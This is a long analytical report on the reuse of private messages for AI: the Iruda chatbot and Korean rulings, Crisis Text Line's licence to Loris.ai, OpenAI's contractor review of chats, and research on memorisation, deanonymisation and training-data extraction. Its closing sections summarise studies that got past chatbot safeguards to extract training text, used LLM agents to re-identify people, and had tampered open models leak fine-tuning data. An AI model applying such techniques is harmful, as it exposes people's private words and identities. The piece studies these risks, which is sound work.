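Accounts differ on how precise the locations were. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* says they left out districts and neighbourhoods. Jo says they included them, and so does Park (2021) in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, an article in a Korean law journal. The Korean accounts are probably right, which would make people easier to identify. "Jiwon, from Seoul" could be any of thousands of people, but a friend might well recognise a Jiwon from a particular neighbourhood who is arguing with her boyfriend. The file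 was tiny compared with the reply database, but anyone could have copied it during those fifteen months, and taking it down would not have removed the copies.

Scatter Lab suspended Iruda in January 2021, within weeks of its launch. Yonhap attributes the suspension to complaints about the chatbot's offensive language towards sexual minorities. By then the Commission was investigating how the company had used people's messages.

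### Why "new service development" was not consent

The Commission announced on 28 April 2021 that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's main privacy law. The most important violations concerned consent.

Scatter Lab's privacy policies for Science of Love and Text At listed "new service development" among the purposes of data collection, and Park explains that the company treated logging in as agreement to the policy. The Commission held that this did not amount to consent to the use of people's messages for Iruda. People who had signed up to have a relationship analysed could not have anticipated from those words that Scatter Lab would build a chatbot out of their messages, and the company could not assume that they had agreed to a service that might reveal their conversations to others. The Commission concluded that Scatter Lab had used the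 data beyond the purpose for which it was collected, exposing people to harm they could not foresee.

This reasoning seems right, because "new service development" would cover a horoscope or a debt-collection tool as easily as a chatbot. Even a careful reader would not have known what she was agreeing to. Google's privacy notice for Gemini contains a very similar phrase, but Google also tells users that it uses their chats to improve its models.

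The decision's reach beyond chatbots like Iruda is less clear. The Commission objected to the use of messages in developing Iruda as well as in operating it, so a company in Scatter Lab's position would have needed clearer permission even if it had only trained a generative model on those messages. Such a company could argue that its users faced a much smaller risk of exposure, since the worry about revealing conversations applies most strongly to the reply database.

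Park, a partner in a Korean law firm, explains that companies often don't know what they will build when they collect data, and that it is hard to go back to people for consent later. They therefore describe their purposes vaguely, which makes the consent invalid. This is a real problem for companies that have lost contact with the people in their old datasets, but it is a weaker excuse for Scatter Lab, which ran both apps and could have shown their users a message. After the complaints began, the company said it would add a notice and a confirmation step before people used its conversation analysis.

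### The other violations and the fine

Some of the remaining violations concerned how the two apps themselves handled data. Scatter Lab had not informed users clearly enough when it asked for their consent. It had also processed information about their sex lives without the separate consent that Korean law requires, a serious failing for a service that invited couples' private messages. It kept the personal information of users who had closed their accounts, and did not destroy or separately store the data of those inactive for more than a year. Someone who had deleted the app after a breakup might reasonably have thought the company no longer had their messages.

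The GitHub file broke a different rule. Korean law gives companies more freedom with pseudonymised data, in which they have removed or replaced identifying details so that it can't be linked to a person without additional information. But when they share such data with others, they must not include information that could be used to identify someone. The Commission found that the names, places and relationships in the file could be used to identify people.

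Two violations concerned children, one for the apps and one for Iruda. Companies in South Korea need a parent's or guardian's consent to collect personal information from a child under 14. Scatter Lab set no age limit for its apps. Yonhap reports that it collected the information of 48,000 children through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Iruda. The total is 207,000, but children who used more than one service may be counted more than once. A better description of Iruda would not have solved this problem, because children under 14 could not give valid consent alone even if they understood it. Scatter Lab promised to restrict its services for under-14s.

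The Commission ordered the company to correct its practices and pay 103.3 million won (then about US$92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. That is about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, far less than the price of one affection test. The Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed about the case.

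### The court's judgment

The fine did not compensate anyone, but about 300 people had signed up for a joint lawsuit in January 2021. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the plaintiffs' favour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court's Civil Division)*, the court found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent, and rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was scientific research.

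The two defences are linked. IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* explains that Korean law lets companies use pseudonymised data without consent for certain purposes, including statistics and scientific research. If Scatter Lab had both pseudonymised the data and used it for a permitted purpose, its failure to obtain proper consent might not have mattered.

The research argument had some basis. Park reads the exception as allowing companies to pseudonymise data to develop new services, which would cover much commercial work. But even if training Iruda's model was research, sending women's sentences to Facebook users was an ordinary part of running a product.

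Pseudonymisation was even harder to defend, given what the Commission had found about names and phone numbers. Park points out that finding and removing every personal detail in free text is very difficult in practice, and argues that the law should not punish companies for missing some unless they do so intentionally or through gross negligence. That allowance is sensible for a company that filters its data and overlooks a nickname, but it would do little to protect one that left names, phone numbers and addresses in place.

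The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly US$73 to US$290), as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. If all 600,000 users had received the minimum, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the Commission's fine. The total penalty therefore depends mostly on how many people sue. Scatter Lab had appealed by July 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as in effect but under appeal.

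### What became of the data and the model

Before the Commission finished its investigation, Scatter Lab said it planned to destroy Iruda's deep learning model and the database of 100 million sentences. Kang reports that the plaintiffs asked a court to preserve the reply database and the much larger collection of original conversations, because without this evidence they might be unable to prove what the company had done. People in this position want the company to stop holding their messages but need the messages preserved until the case ends. A sealed copy that the company could not use would have met both needs.

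As Kang describes it, the plan covered the model and the reply database but not the original logs. Scatter Lab had offered to delete logs only for users who did not want their data used for training. This again left individuals to opt out, including people who had stopped using the apps and might never hear about the offer.

Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in 2022. Neither the announced destruction plan nor the relaunch shows whether the company destroyed the old model. A company can delete a model and train a new one on the same logs, so an inspector would need to check that the old model was gone and trace the data used to train the new one.

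### How Scatter Lab promoted Iruda

Choi reports that Scatter Lab promoted its collection of 10 billion KakaoTalk messages as a reason for the AI's performance, and that Iruda was said to have learned to talk like a real person from conversations between real couples. This was an effective selling point because the intimacy of the messages made the character seem natural.

It also weakens the company's position on consent. Scatter Lab explained its use of the messages in one plain sentence to attract users to Iruda, but described that use only as "new service development" to the people who had supplied the messages. Some of them learned what had happened only after the chatbot became popular. One complained of not knowing that the data "would be used for such a service".

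None of the eight violations that Jo lists concerned the promotion itself, and later cases bear more directly on whether a company needs separate permission to advertise such a character. But because Iruda's replies were sentences that real people had written, an advertisement showing a sample chat could have published a woman's private message.

### The partners who never used the apps

Suppose Minjun uploads two years of messages from his girlfriend, Seoyeon, to find out whether she loves him. He probably won't ask her first, since asking would reveal his doubts and might change how she writes to him. An app that tests a partner's affection is most useful to people who want to keep the test secret, so its customers are especially unlikely to ask for their partner's consent.

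Seoyeon might also be the kind of person whose messages Scatter Lab wanted, a woman in her twenties talking to someone she loved. If the company used both sides of the uploaded chats, Iruda could have sent her words to strangers even though she had never installed either app. The reported figure of 600,000 is the number of users, so it does not show how many partners' messages the company held. A partner like her could not have asked for deletion or joined the lawsuit unless she had found out about the upload.

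Minjun could argue that people often show their partners' messages to friends when they want advice. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, this may be an appropriate flow of information if the friend reads a few lines in confidence. Having an app analyse the messages is arguably similar if it deletes them afterwards. Keeping them to build a public chatbot changes both who receives Seoyeon's words and the conditions under which she shared them.

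Minjun could not consent for Seoyeon, however clearly the company asked him. Scatter Lab could have discarded the partner's side after each analysis, but a chatbot learns to respond from messages paired with their replies, so the remaining half would have been much less useful. Alternatively, the company could have asked both people before reusing their conversation and kept only the chats where both agreed. The collection would have been far smaller, since many users would not have wanted their partners to be asked.

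## Crisis Text Line: helpline conversations used for customer service software

Scatter Lab mentioned only "new service development" to the people whose messages it used. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that offers free support by text message, specifically promised on its website in 2016 that its conversations would not be used commercially: "Never ever ever." In January 2018 it licensed de-identified transcripts to Loris.ai, a for-profit company that it had created and partly owned. Loris went on to sell customer service software.

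Iruda's users saw what appeared to be real people's names and bank details, but the main objection to Loris applied even if no one's name was disclosed.

### How a helpline came to own a software company

Crisis Text Line, which opened in August 2013, connects people in distress with trained volunteers by text message. By January 2018, its volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people about suicidal behaviour, self-harm, bullying and other crises (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019, *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*). The helpline has to store these messages because people often return to a conversation hours or days later.

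The promise about commercial use appeared on a page for academic researchers. Reierson, a former volunteer, traced what happened to it in a journal article, *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024). By 29 July 2017 the page led to a statement of "data philosophy" that no longer contained the promise. Crisis Text Line created Loris on 16 November 2017 and granted it the licence on 10 January 2018. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both parties to the licence.

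Crisis Text Line was open about its ownership of Loris. "We literally own it," it wrote in *What is Loris.ai?*, a March 2018 post that described the helpline as the majority shareholder. Loris also pledged to share some of its revenue. Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements With Supplementary Information* (2020), which cover 2018, treat Loris as a subsidiary and record $2 million from the sale of Loris shares. A year later the helpline owned no more than half. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements With Supplementary Information* (2020) describe "significant influence, but not control" and value the stake at $53. The accounting method starts from what the owner paid, not from a market price, so the figure suggests that the helpline contributed data, training materials and a well-known name but almost no cash.

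Loris hired its own chief executive in August 2019, and Lublin stopped running the helpline in June 2020. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes the helpline as saying that Loris received scrubbed conversation data, labels for the issues discussed and parts of the training course. Loris had to request the data and could not browse it freely.

### Training counsellors

A student who is afraid he might harm himself may text the helpline at night. If the volunteer's questions help him feel safe enough to sleep, the helpline could use the conversation to teach new volunteers what to ask.

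The student did not text for this purpose, so it is a secondary use. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the helpline's board, supported it anyway. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), she argues that training counsellors on texters' conversations without explicit consent was ethical, and that refusing to would have been unethical. She takes a similar view of the software that decides whom to answer first when there are too few counsellors, although she admits that its signals can be biased.

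Her argument is persuasive for training counsellors. The student received good help partly because his counsellor had learned from earlier texters' conversations, and the next person will benefit from his in the same way. The helpline would still need to remove details that a new volunteer might recognise, but few people who wanted its help would object to it using their conversations to improve that help.

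### Academic research

Research uses the conversations outside the helpline. Although boyd generally opposed research on company data without users' consent, she made an exception for studies that could help counsellors and texters.

Pisani and colleagues describe a pilot programme that cost about $900,000. A data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions helped set the rules and review proposals. The helpline accepted 20 of more than 100 applications. Each team needed approval from its university's ethics board and received only the data its project required, on a remote computer with copying disabled. Projects could not "target for-profit ventures".

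Texters had not agreed to be studied, however, and ethics board review only partly made up for this. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Authors' Reply*, a later defence of the programme, that such boards often do not count analysis of de-identified records as human subjects research. A board that takes this view may never ask whether the texters consented. Reierson adds that some texters were children, for whom research rules are stricter.

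The helpline could have asked for permission in the optional survey it already offered after conversations, when many people would be calmer. The resulting sample would have been smaller and less representative, which matters for research on suicide. There is therefore a reasonable case for also using conversations from people who had not given permission, under independent review, if the findings are useful to people in crisis.

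The 2019 article also reported that the helpline had considered a separate company for sharing data with researchers and decided against it. It did not mention Loris, which had by then held a licence for a year. According to a *Correction* (2024) in the same journal, two of the authors, both leaders at the helpline, knew about the licence when they submitted the article. The ethics committee's outside members did not know about it, including the seven who co-wrote the article. The article described the pilot's ban on commercial projects, but the helpline had made a commercial deal of its own after the pilot ended.

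### From empathy training to customer service

Loris's original purpose was closer to the helpline's. Volunteers had said their training helped them at work and at home, and Lublin proposed selling similar training to companies. Some board members hoped for dividends, but boyd says she voted for Loris because fewer people might need a crisis line if more people had a counsellor's skills. By her account, the agreement allowed Loris to use the data only to build models for training that would improve mental health more broadly.

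Mashable, citing a former employee, reports that Loris moved from training videos to customer service software in late 2018. A job candidate remembered Lublin considering such software as early as March. In 2019 Loris began building a browser extension that analysed the emotional tone of customers' messages and suggested replies. Loris told Mashable that this was "the same concept of empathetic conversational training" in a different medium.

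That is a stretch, because companies buy the software to keep customers and handle complaints faster, even if an agent who gently explains why a customer cannot return some shoes may be showing real kindness. If the agreement was as narrow as boyd remembers, this product arguably fell outside it. The helpline was also poorly placed to object because, although it had the right to a seat on Loris's board, it did not name a replacement when Loris asked Lublin to leave.

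The student could therefore accept the use of his conversation to train counsellors, and perhaps its use in research, but reject its use in software for handling refunds. None of these uses rested on his informed consent, so consent cannot explain the difference. Training counsellors serves the purpose for which he texted, and research may serve it indirectly, but the refund software does not. On Nissenbaum's theory, the norms of a crisis conversation would count against using it for that software even if Loris never learned who he was.

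In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025), the journal's editor Gunther Eysenbach cites research showing that people generally distrust commercial use of data more than use for pure research. He suggests that the helpline's main mistake may have been to assume that people who accepted research use would also accept commercial use.

### Consent given in distress

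The helpline first defended the arrangement by saying it had disclosed it. It sent every texter a link to its terms before the conversation and took continuing the conversation as agreement. The news organisation Politico reported in January 2022 that the disclosure was about 50 paragraphs long.

A person in crisis is unlikely to read 50 paragraphs of terms of service, and the helpline's leaders knew this; boyd had advised colleagues to assume that nobody would read them, and writes that "A ToS is not consent". In the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Jennifer King, who later led the comparison of six chatbot companies, questioned whether texters had given "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent".

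Even texters who read all the terms did not have a free choice, because they had to agree to them to use the service and could refuse the commercial use only by giving up the conversation. Someone who refuses to let their chats train ChatGPT loses very little by comparison. Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword, which boyd says counsellors were trained to explain to those who asked. But texters who didn't know about the commercial use had no reason to ask how to stop it.

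The helpline had a good reason to keep the process short, since every extra question might drive away somebody who needs help. But that is a reason to ask for consent later or to do without the commercial use, not to treat a link as consent. The helpline does sometimes act without consent, for example by sending emergency services when a texter's life is in immediate danger. As boyd argues, other values can outweigh consent in such cases. Saving the student's life is one of those values, but improving a shop's customer service is not.

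Reierson argues that the volunteers, who wrote the other half of each conversation, had not given informed consent either. Trujillo, the helpline's current chief executive, replied in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that all volunteers had accepted a policy disclosing that the helpline might share anonymised data with researchers. This at least partly answers the complaint about research, but a volunteer who read that the data might go to researchers would not have expected it to go to a software company.

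### Why scrubbing the data was not enough

Crisis Text Line also stressed that it had removed personally identifiable information. Experts told Politico that this might not prevent re-identification, because researchers had traced individuals in other supposedly anonymous data, including records of New York taxi rides. The helpline took this risk seriously in its research programme, where it also blurred details such as the name of a texter's university. According to boyd, it modelled the agreement with Loris on its agreements with researchers, which assumed that re-identification might be possible.

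The helpline supported its claims about scrubbing by quoting the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, which had called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) objected that the helpline had taken the phrase out of context. The phrase came from a 2018 letter supporting the helpline's application to receive phone locations in emergencies. EPIC had based its praise on a discussion of data sharing for academic research, and had not done a technical review or discussed Loris with the helpline. Reierson notes that the helpline also cited the article by Pisani and colleagues in its defence, although that article described a programme that excluded commercial projects.

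EPIC's main objection was to extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, a problem that better scrubbing of the data could not solve. Similarly, if a hospital removed donors' names from donated blood and sold it to a cosmetics company, the donors could reasonably be angry even though nobody could identify them, because they gave their blood to help patients. Removing names protects people from exposure but gives them no say over how their contribution is used.

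The wrong to the student is smaller than in Iruda's case, because his conversation is still private, he still got help and he will never notice the software. But the data sharing could also discourage people from seeking help if they knew about it. Wired's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* imagines the helpline telling a texter that it will use the conversation to help build a customer support tool, and asks whether that person would keep texting. Some probably would not, and for a suicide helpline even a small number matters. The helpline could estimate that number by asking about this in its survey.

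EPIC's position may still be too broad. A company that charged other crisis lines for better counsellor training would also make money from these conversations, yet many texters might welcome it. How much the new purpose differs from the student's seems to matter more than whether anyone profits.

### Money for the mission

The remaining defence was that Loris would help to pay for a free service. The 2018 post included the line "Why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?", and boyd complains that large technology companies sent people in crisis to the helpline without paying enough towards the cost. The board had turned down other offers, including some from groups that wanted to buy the data outright.

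The accounts give this some support. In 2017 the helpline took in $4.6 million and spent $10.8 million. These figures overstate the gap, because the helpline recorded some grants in full before it spent them, and it still had net assets of $20.8 million. Contributions rose to $25 million in 2018, and annual revenue was $49 million by 2020, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* (2022). The financial case for Loris was therefore strongest when the board approved it and weakened soon afterwards.

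Over four years, Loris paid the helpline about $21,000, all of it rent for office space. That would have covered about ten hours of the helpline's spending at its 2019 rate. Loris had not yet produced any revenue to share. The board could not have known in advance how little Loris would bring in, and a successful Loris might have paid for many more counsellors. But the helpline could have sold its training course without licensing any transcripts. The board discussed running paid training itself and decided against it, partly because it might distract from the core service.

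### What Loris kept, and what it advertised

After staff raised concerns about the organisation in 2020, the board froze the agreement with Loris but put off a decision on ending it until 2022. As chair, boyd chose to deal with other staff complaints first. Politico published its report on 28 January 2022, and the helpline initially defended the arrangement. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports that Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the helpline to stop on 31 January. That evening, under public pressure but without an order from any regulator, the helpline ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

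Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* calls the deletion a "request" and adds that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. Trujillo later wrote that the helpline had "required" the return or deletion of the data. Neither statement confirms that Loris complied, and neither mentions models. American regulators have ordered other companies to destroy models along with the data used to build them, but the helpline's request covered only the data.

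It is unclear whether there was such a model to destroy. In August 2021 Loris advertised that intelligence from "analysing nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI. After the scandal it told Mashable that it had developed its software using counsellors' techniques and choice of words, not texters' language. A former employee said the helpline's data had been of no real use. Loris' *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company has "baked all of our learning into enterprise software". If that includes lessons from counsellors' conversations, deleting the transcripts would not remove those lessons from the software.

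The figure of 200 million also looks doubtful. Trujillo gives nearly 10 million conversations and nearly 300 million messages, or about 30 messages per conversation. At that rate, 200 million messages would make up about 6.7 million conversations, the total that the helpline reported in early 2022 for its whole history. Loris had stopped receiving data two years earlier. Unless earlier conversations were much longer, the advertisement probably described the helpline's archive rather than the data Loris had analysed.

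Loris kept using the connection to sell its product long after it stopped receiving data. Until early 2022, its website called the company a spin-off of the "celebrated" helpline and said the company had "learned from the largest mental health data set in history". If this was true, conversations with people in crisis had helped to shape a customer service tool. But if the former employee was right, the conversations were more useful to Loris as advertising than as data, and removing the names did not prevent that use.

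## What reviewers see and what a trained model can repeat

People who text a crisis line know that a volunteer will read their messages, but people who write to ChatGPT may assume that only software will. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. A private message can reach a stranger when a reviewer reads it or when a model trained on it repeats it. Companies rely heavily on removing names to reduce both risks.

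### Project Lily

Cox's report for the news site 404 Media drew on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts. Reviewers could read whole conversations but could not see usernames. They could also see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says this summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and where they might live.

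Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that reviewers checked whether each reply answered the question and looked for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". Their guidelines let ChatGPT write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Reviewers flagged only obvious factual mistakes, and they worked separately from the teams that handle threats of self-harm. The job paid more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often conflicted.

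Paid review can make ChatGPT better. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering in 2025, and a paid reviewer who looks for flattery can help counteract that. But a reviewer doesn't need to know where someone lives to notice that a reply is condescending. The memory summary helps reviewers only when the reply drew on it, so OpenAI could show it to them in those cases and hide it otherwise.

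Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that this could happen. The company did not answer before he published, but later pointed to a help page. In early December 2026, OpenAI stated on one of its help pages that a "limited number" of staff and "trusted service providers" could read chats to improve its models unless the user had opted out. It also asked people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. But the June version of the company's main page about training on chats did not mention human readers.

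King and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI disclosed the practice in its documents, but a user would have had to look in the right one, and the phrase "a limited number" would hardly lead them to expect hundreds. Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers. Anthropic says it reviews the chats of users who have the training setting on, after removing account identifiers, and Google mentions human review in Gemini itself.

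Constantin argues that OpenAI must tell people about sharing their data even if it removes usernames. In *EDPS v SRB*, the European Union's highest court held in September 2025 that an organisation must inform people before passing on their data, even if the recipient could not identify them. European law allows a company to name only the kinds of recipient, so "trusted service providers" may satisfy it, though an ordinary user learns very little from the phrase.

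Reviewers have a duty of confidentiality, and OpenAI says it logs their access, yet real prompts still reached a journalist. The journalist was investigating the practice and had no interest in exposing users, but someone who did could have obtained the prompts the same way.

### What the filter removes

Before reviewers see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details. *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter* lists eight kinds that the filter looks for: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of these covers health, so the filter would not mask the miscarriage in the invented message. It might also leave St Anne's unmasked, because a hospital's name does not clearly fit any category.

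On a corrected version of a standard benchmark, the filter found 98.08% of the details it should have found. That is very good for a tool of this kind, but it means the filter missed about one detail in 52. If a long conversation contains ten details and the misses are independent, the chance that the filter will miss at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.9808¹⁰).

The filter can also perform much worse on unfamiliar text. OpenAI reports that a little extra training raised its score on one specialised task from 54% to 96%, on a measure that combines missed details with false alarms. OpenAI uses a version trained further on its own data, which should do better than the public one, but it has not published that version's score on real chats.

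Short messages are harder to filter because they contain less context. "I miss Jordan" could refer to a man or a country. OpenAI told 404 Media that sensitive details get through, especially in shorter sessions. It describes the filter as "not an anonymization tool", so the company is promising only to try to remove personal information.

### What people tell chatbots

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's stored chats, so most of the evidence about what people write comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 2.5 million volunteered exchanges between user and chatbot.

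Mireshghallah and colleagues studied what people revealed in chatbot conversations and what they were doing at the time. They read conversations to draw up lists of tasks and sensitive subjects, then used GPT-4 to sort a larger sample into these categories. They used separate software to search for names and other identifying details.

Identifying details turned up in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who want a translation paste in a whole letter from a landlord or a clinic, including the names in it. Code can contain its author's email address or a database password. Advice to "think before you share" is therefore only partly useful, because many of these users would not have thought they were sharing anything.

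WildChat's users may not be typical. They knew that strangers could read their conversations, which should have made them more careful than ordinary ChatGPT users, but they didn't need an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. It is hard to tell which way this skews the results. The result for translation probably holds more widely, since people everywhere translate letters with names in them.

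### Identifying people from what remains

Even if a filter masked every name, the remaining details could together identify a user. Suppose a conversation shows that the user is a woman in a city of 500,000 people. About 250,000 people fit that description. If she is also a vet, and one woman in 2,000 is, 125 remain. If one in 50 of those has young twins, and she does too, only two or three remain. Privacy Filter has no category for any of these details, except perhaps the city.

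Finding those two or three people used to take an investigator hours of searching. Language models with web access have made it much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 de-identified transcripts of interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave widely available models 24 of the scientists' interviews. The models linked six of them to particular publications, which revealed the authors' names and in some cases pointed to a single person.

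Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested the same transcripts in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* and identified nine of the 125 scientists, or about 7%. They also took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they knew, removed identifying details from their profiles and comments, and asked an AI agent to work out who they were. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and when it gave a name, it was right about nine times in ten. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

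These rates don't transfer directly to chats. A scientist who describes a project has usually published something about it, and the Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. The woman who miscarried has probably published nothing about it. But an interview is a single conversation, while a memory summary may condense a year of them. A reviewer who knew her would also need far fewer details to recognize her than a web search would require.

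Wrong answers also matter. If an agent names the wrong person one time in ten, somebody may have to explain to an employer or a husband that they did not make a confession to a chatbot.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Human review exposes a message to a few people under a duty of confidentiality, but a model that had memorised it could show it to anyone. Iruda had a list of sentences that could be searched. A model that memorises text has no such list, so researchers have to test whether it can rebuild a passage word by word.

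*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) uses a common definition, under which a passage is extractable if some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. In the usual test, researchers give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues with the exact words. The model has to get every word right, so small differences in the probability of each word have large effects. If it gives each correct word a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 50-word passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per word, it will do so only about 0.5% of the time, but somebody who tried a thousand times would still almost certainly see the passage at least once.

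A correct continuation does not always prove memorisation, because a model can complete "Please find attached my" without having seen any particular email. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research arguing that tests overestimate memorisation when the prompt contains hints about the continuation.

Counterfactual memorisation deals with this problem by comparing models. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, in essence, as

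mem(*x*) = average of *M*(*f*, *x*) over models trained with *x* − average of *M*(*f*, *x*) over models trained without *x*

where *x* is the passage, *f* is a model and *M* measures how well the model does on the passage. If models that saw the miscarriage message predict its words with 40% accuracy, and models that did not see it manage 35%, then most of the success comes from ordinary English and only five points come from her message. The method is sound but expensive, because it requires training many models, so researchers mostly use it on small ones.

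A third approach, membership inference, tests only whether a given text was in the training data. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare training methods. A successful test is a useful warning sign, but it reveals much less than extraction does, because an attacker must already have the text to run the test.

### What models have repeated

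The early experiments used text from the web. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, generate 600,000 samples of text. They selected 1,800 that seemed likely to contain memorised text and confirmed that 604 did. Some of the memorised text included names, phone numbers and postal addresses, and some came from only one document in the training data.

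Chatbots seemed safer because their makers train them to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they receive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found an unusual request that made ChatGPT stop responding as a chatbot and output raw training text. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI has since blocked that request.

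Blocking one request did not remove what the model had learned. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that chatbots seldom produce training text under the standard tests, but a little further training can make them do so. Researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way. A clean test result may therefore mean that the model has learned not to repeat a passage in its usual conversations but can still repeat it under conditions nobody has tested.

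A model can memorise nearly all of a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. They recovered only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model of the same generation.

A Harry Potter novel is a poor guide to what happens to a private message, though, because the web contains many copies of the book and its most popular passages, whereas the woman wrote her message once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier work in which memorisation rose steadily with both repetition and model size, so her message is safer than the novel but more at risk as models grow. The same paper cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorise more from those with less training text, so a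 message in Faroese may be at greater risk than the same message in Danish.

### Recovering data from later training

Companies mostly use chats in the later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on example replies and training on preferences. What a model retains from these stages is therefore more relevant to users than what it retains from web text.

How much a model memorises depends heavily on how it is trained. Engineers can adjust all of a model's parameters or, with a technique called LoRA, freeze them and train a small set of added numbers. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found that training text was very hard to extract from models trained with LoRA, even under a looser definition of memorisation. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* found that larger models memorised considerably more than smaller ones when training changed their parameters,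 but that memorisation stayed low at every size when training changed only a learned prompt placed before the user's text. These results come from encyclopaedia articles, news summaries and similar text, however, and chatbot companies do not say which method they use on chats.

The risk that a model will repeat a message also depends on the stage of training at which engineers use it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a 2024 experiment in which passages memorised during fine-tuning usually survived later preference training. The experiment found little sign that models memorised the preference data itself. If this held generally, a model would be less likely to repeat the woman's message after engineers used it only to compare two draft emails than after they used it as an example to imitate.

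Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) give some reason for doubt in *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*. They studied models whose later training data are public, including OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, so they could compare each model's output with that data. The models readily reproduced examples from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The researchers counted near-copies by meaning as well as by wording. They conservatively estimate that matching the wording alone would have missed nine-tenths of the recovered data.

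The disagreement may come partly from the training data. The reinforcement learning data consisted of mathematics problems, and in this kind of training a model usually attempts each problem many times. It would normally practise less on a user's request for an email. The counting method also matters. A copy that changes "Ruth" to "Rachel" and keeps the rest would fail a strict word-matching test, but the woman would recognise it immediately.

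The highest recovery rates come from a study of models that had been tampered with. Many companies build chatbots by downloading an open model and fine-tuning it on their customers' conversations. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this data can be recovered if the model's creator tampered with it before release. The researchers tested four models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 user queries in the fine-tuning data word for word, and in more favourable conditions up to 94.9%. There is no evidence that any popular open model has been tampered with in this way, but a company that used one could expose its customers' messages without its customers or engineers noticing anything wrong.

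Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, may create new risks because they can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, including before the words they are given. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests whether somebody who knows a chatbot's reply could recover the private message that prompted it. In one set-up, the model is trained to predict the user's words as well as the reply, which gives it a chance to memorise them. The researchers had no access to the original training data, so they deliberately caused memorisation by fine-tuning. The experiment can therefore show what is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

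Nobody appears to have published a case in which researchers recovered a real user's private chat from a major chatbot. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers would find such a chat hard to recognise. Carlini and Nasr recognised memorised text by finding it on the web. If ChatGPT produced "I miscarried on Tuesday, at eleven weeks", only the woman herself and OpenAI could tell that it was a quotation.

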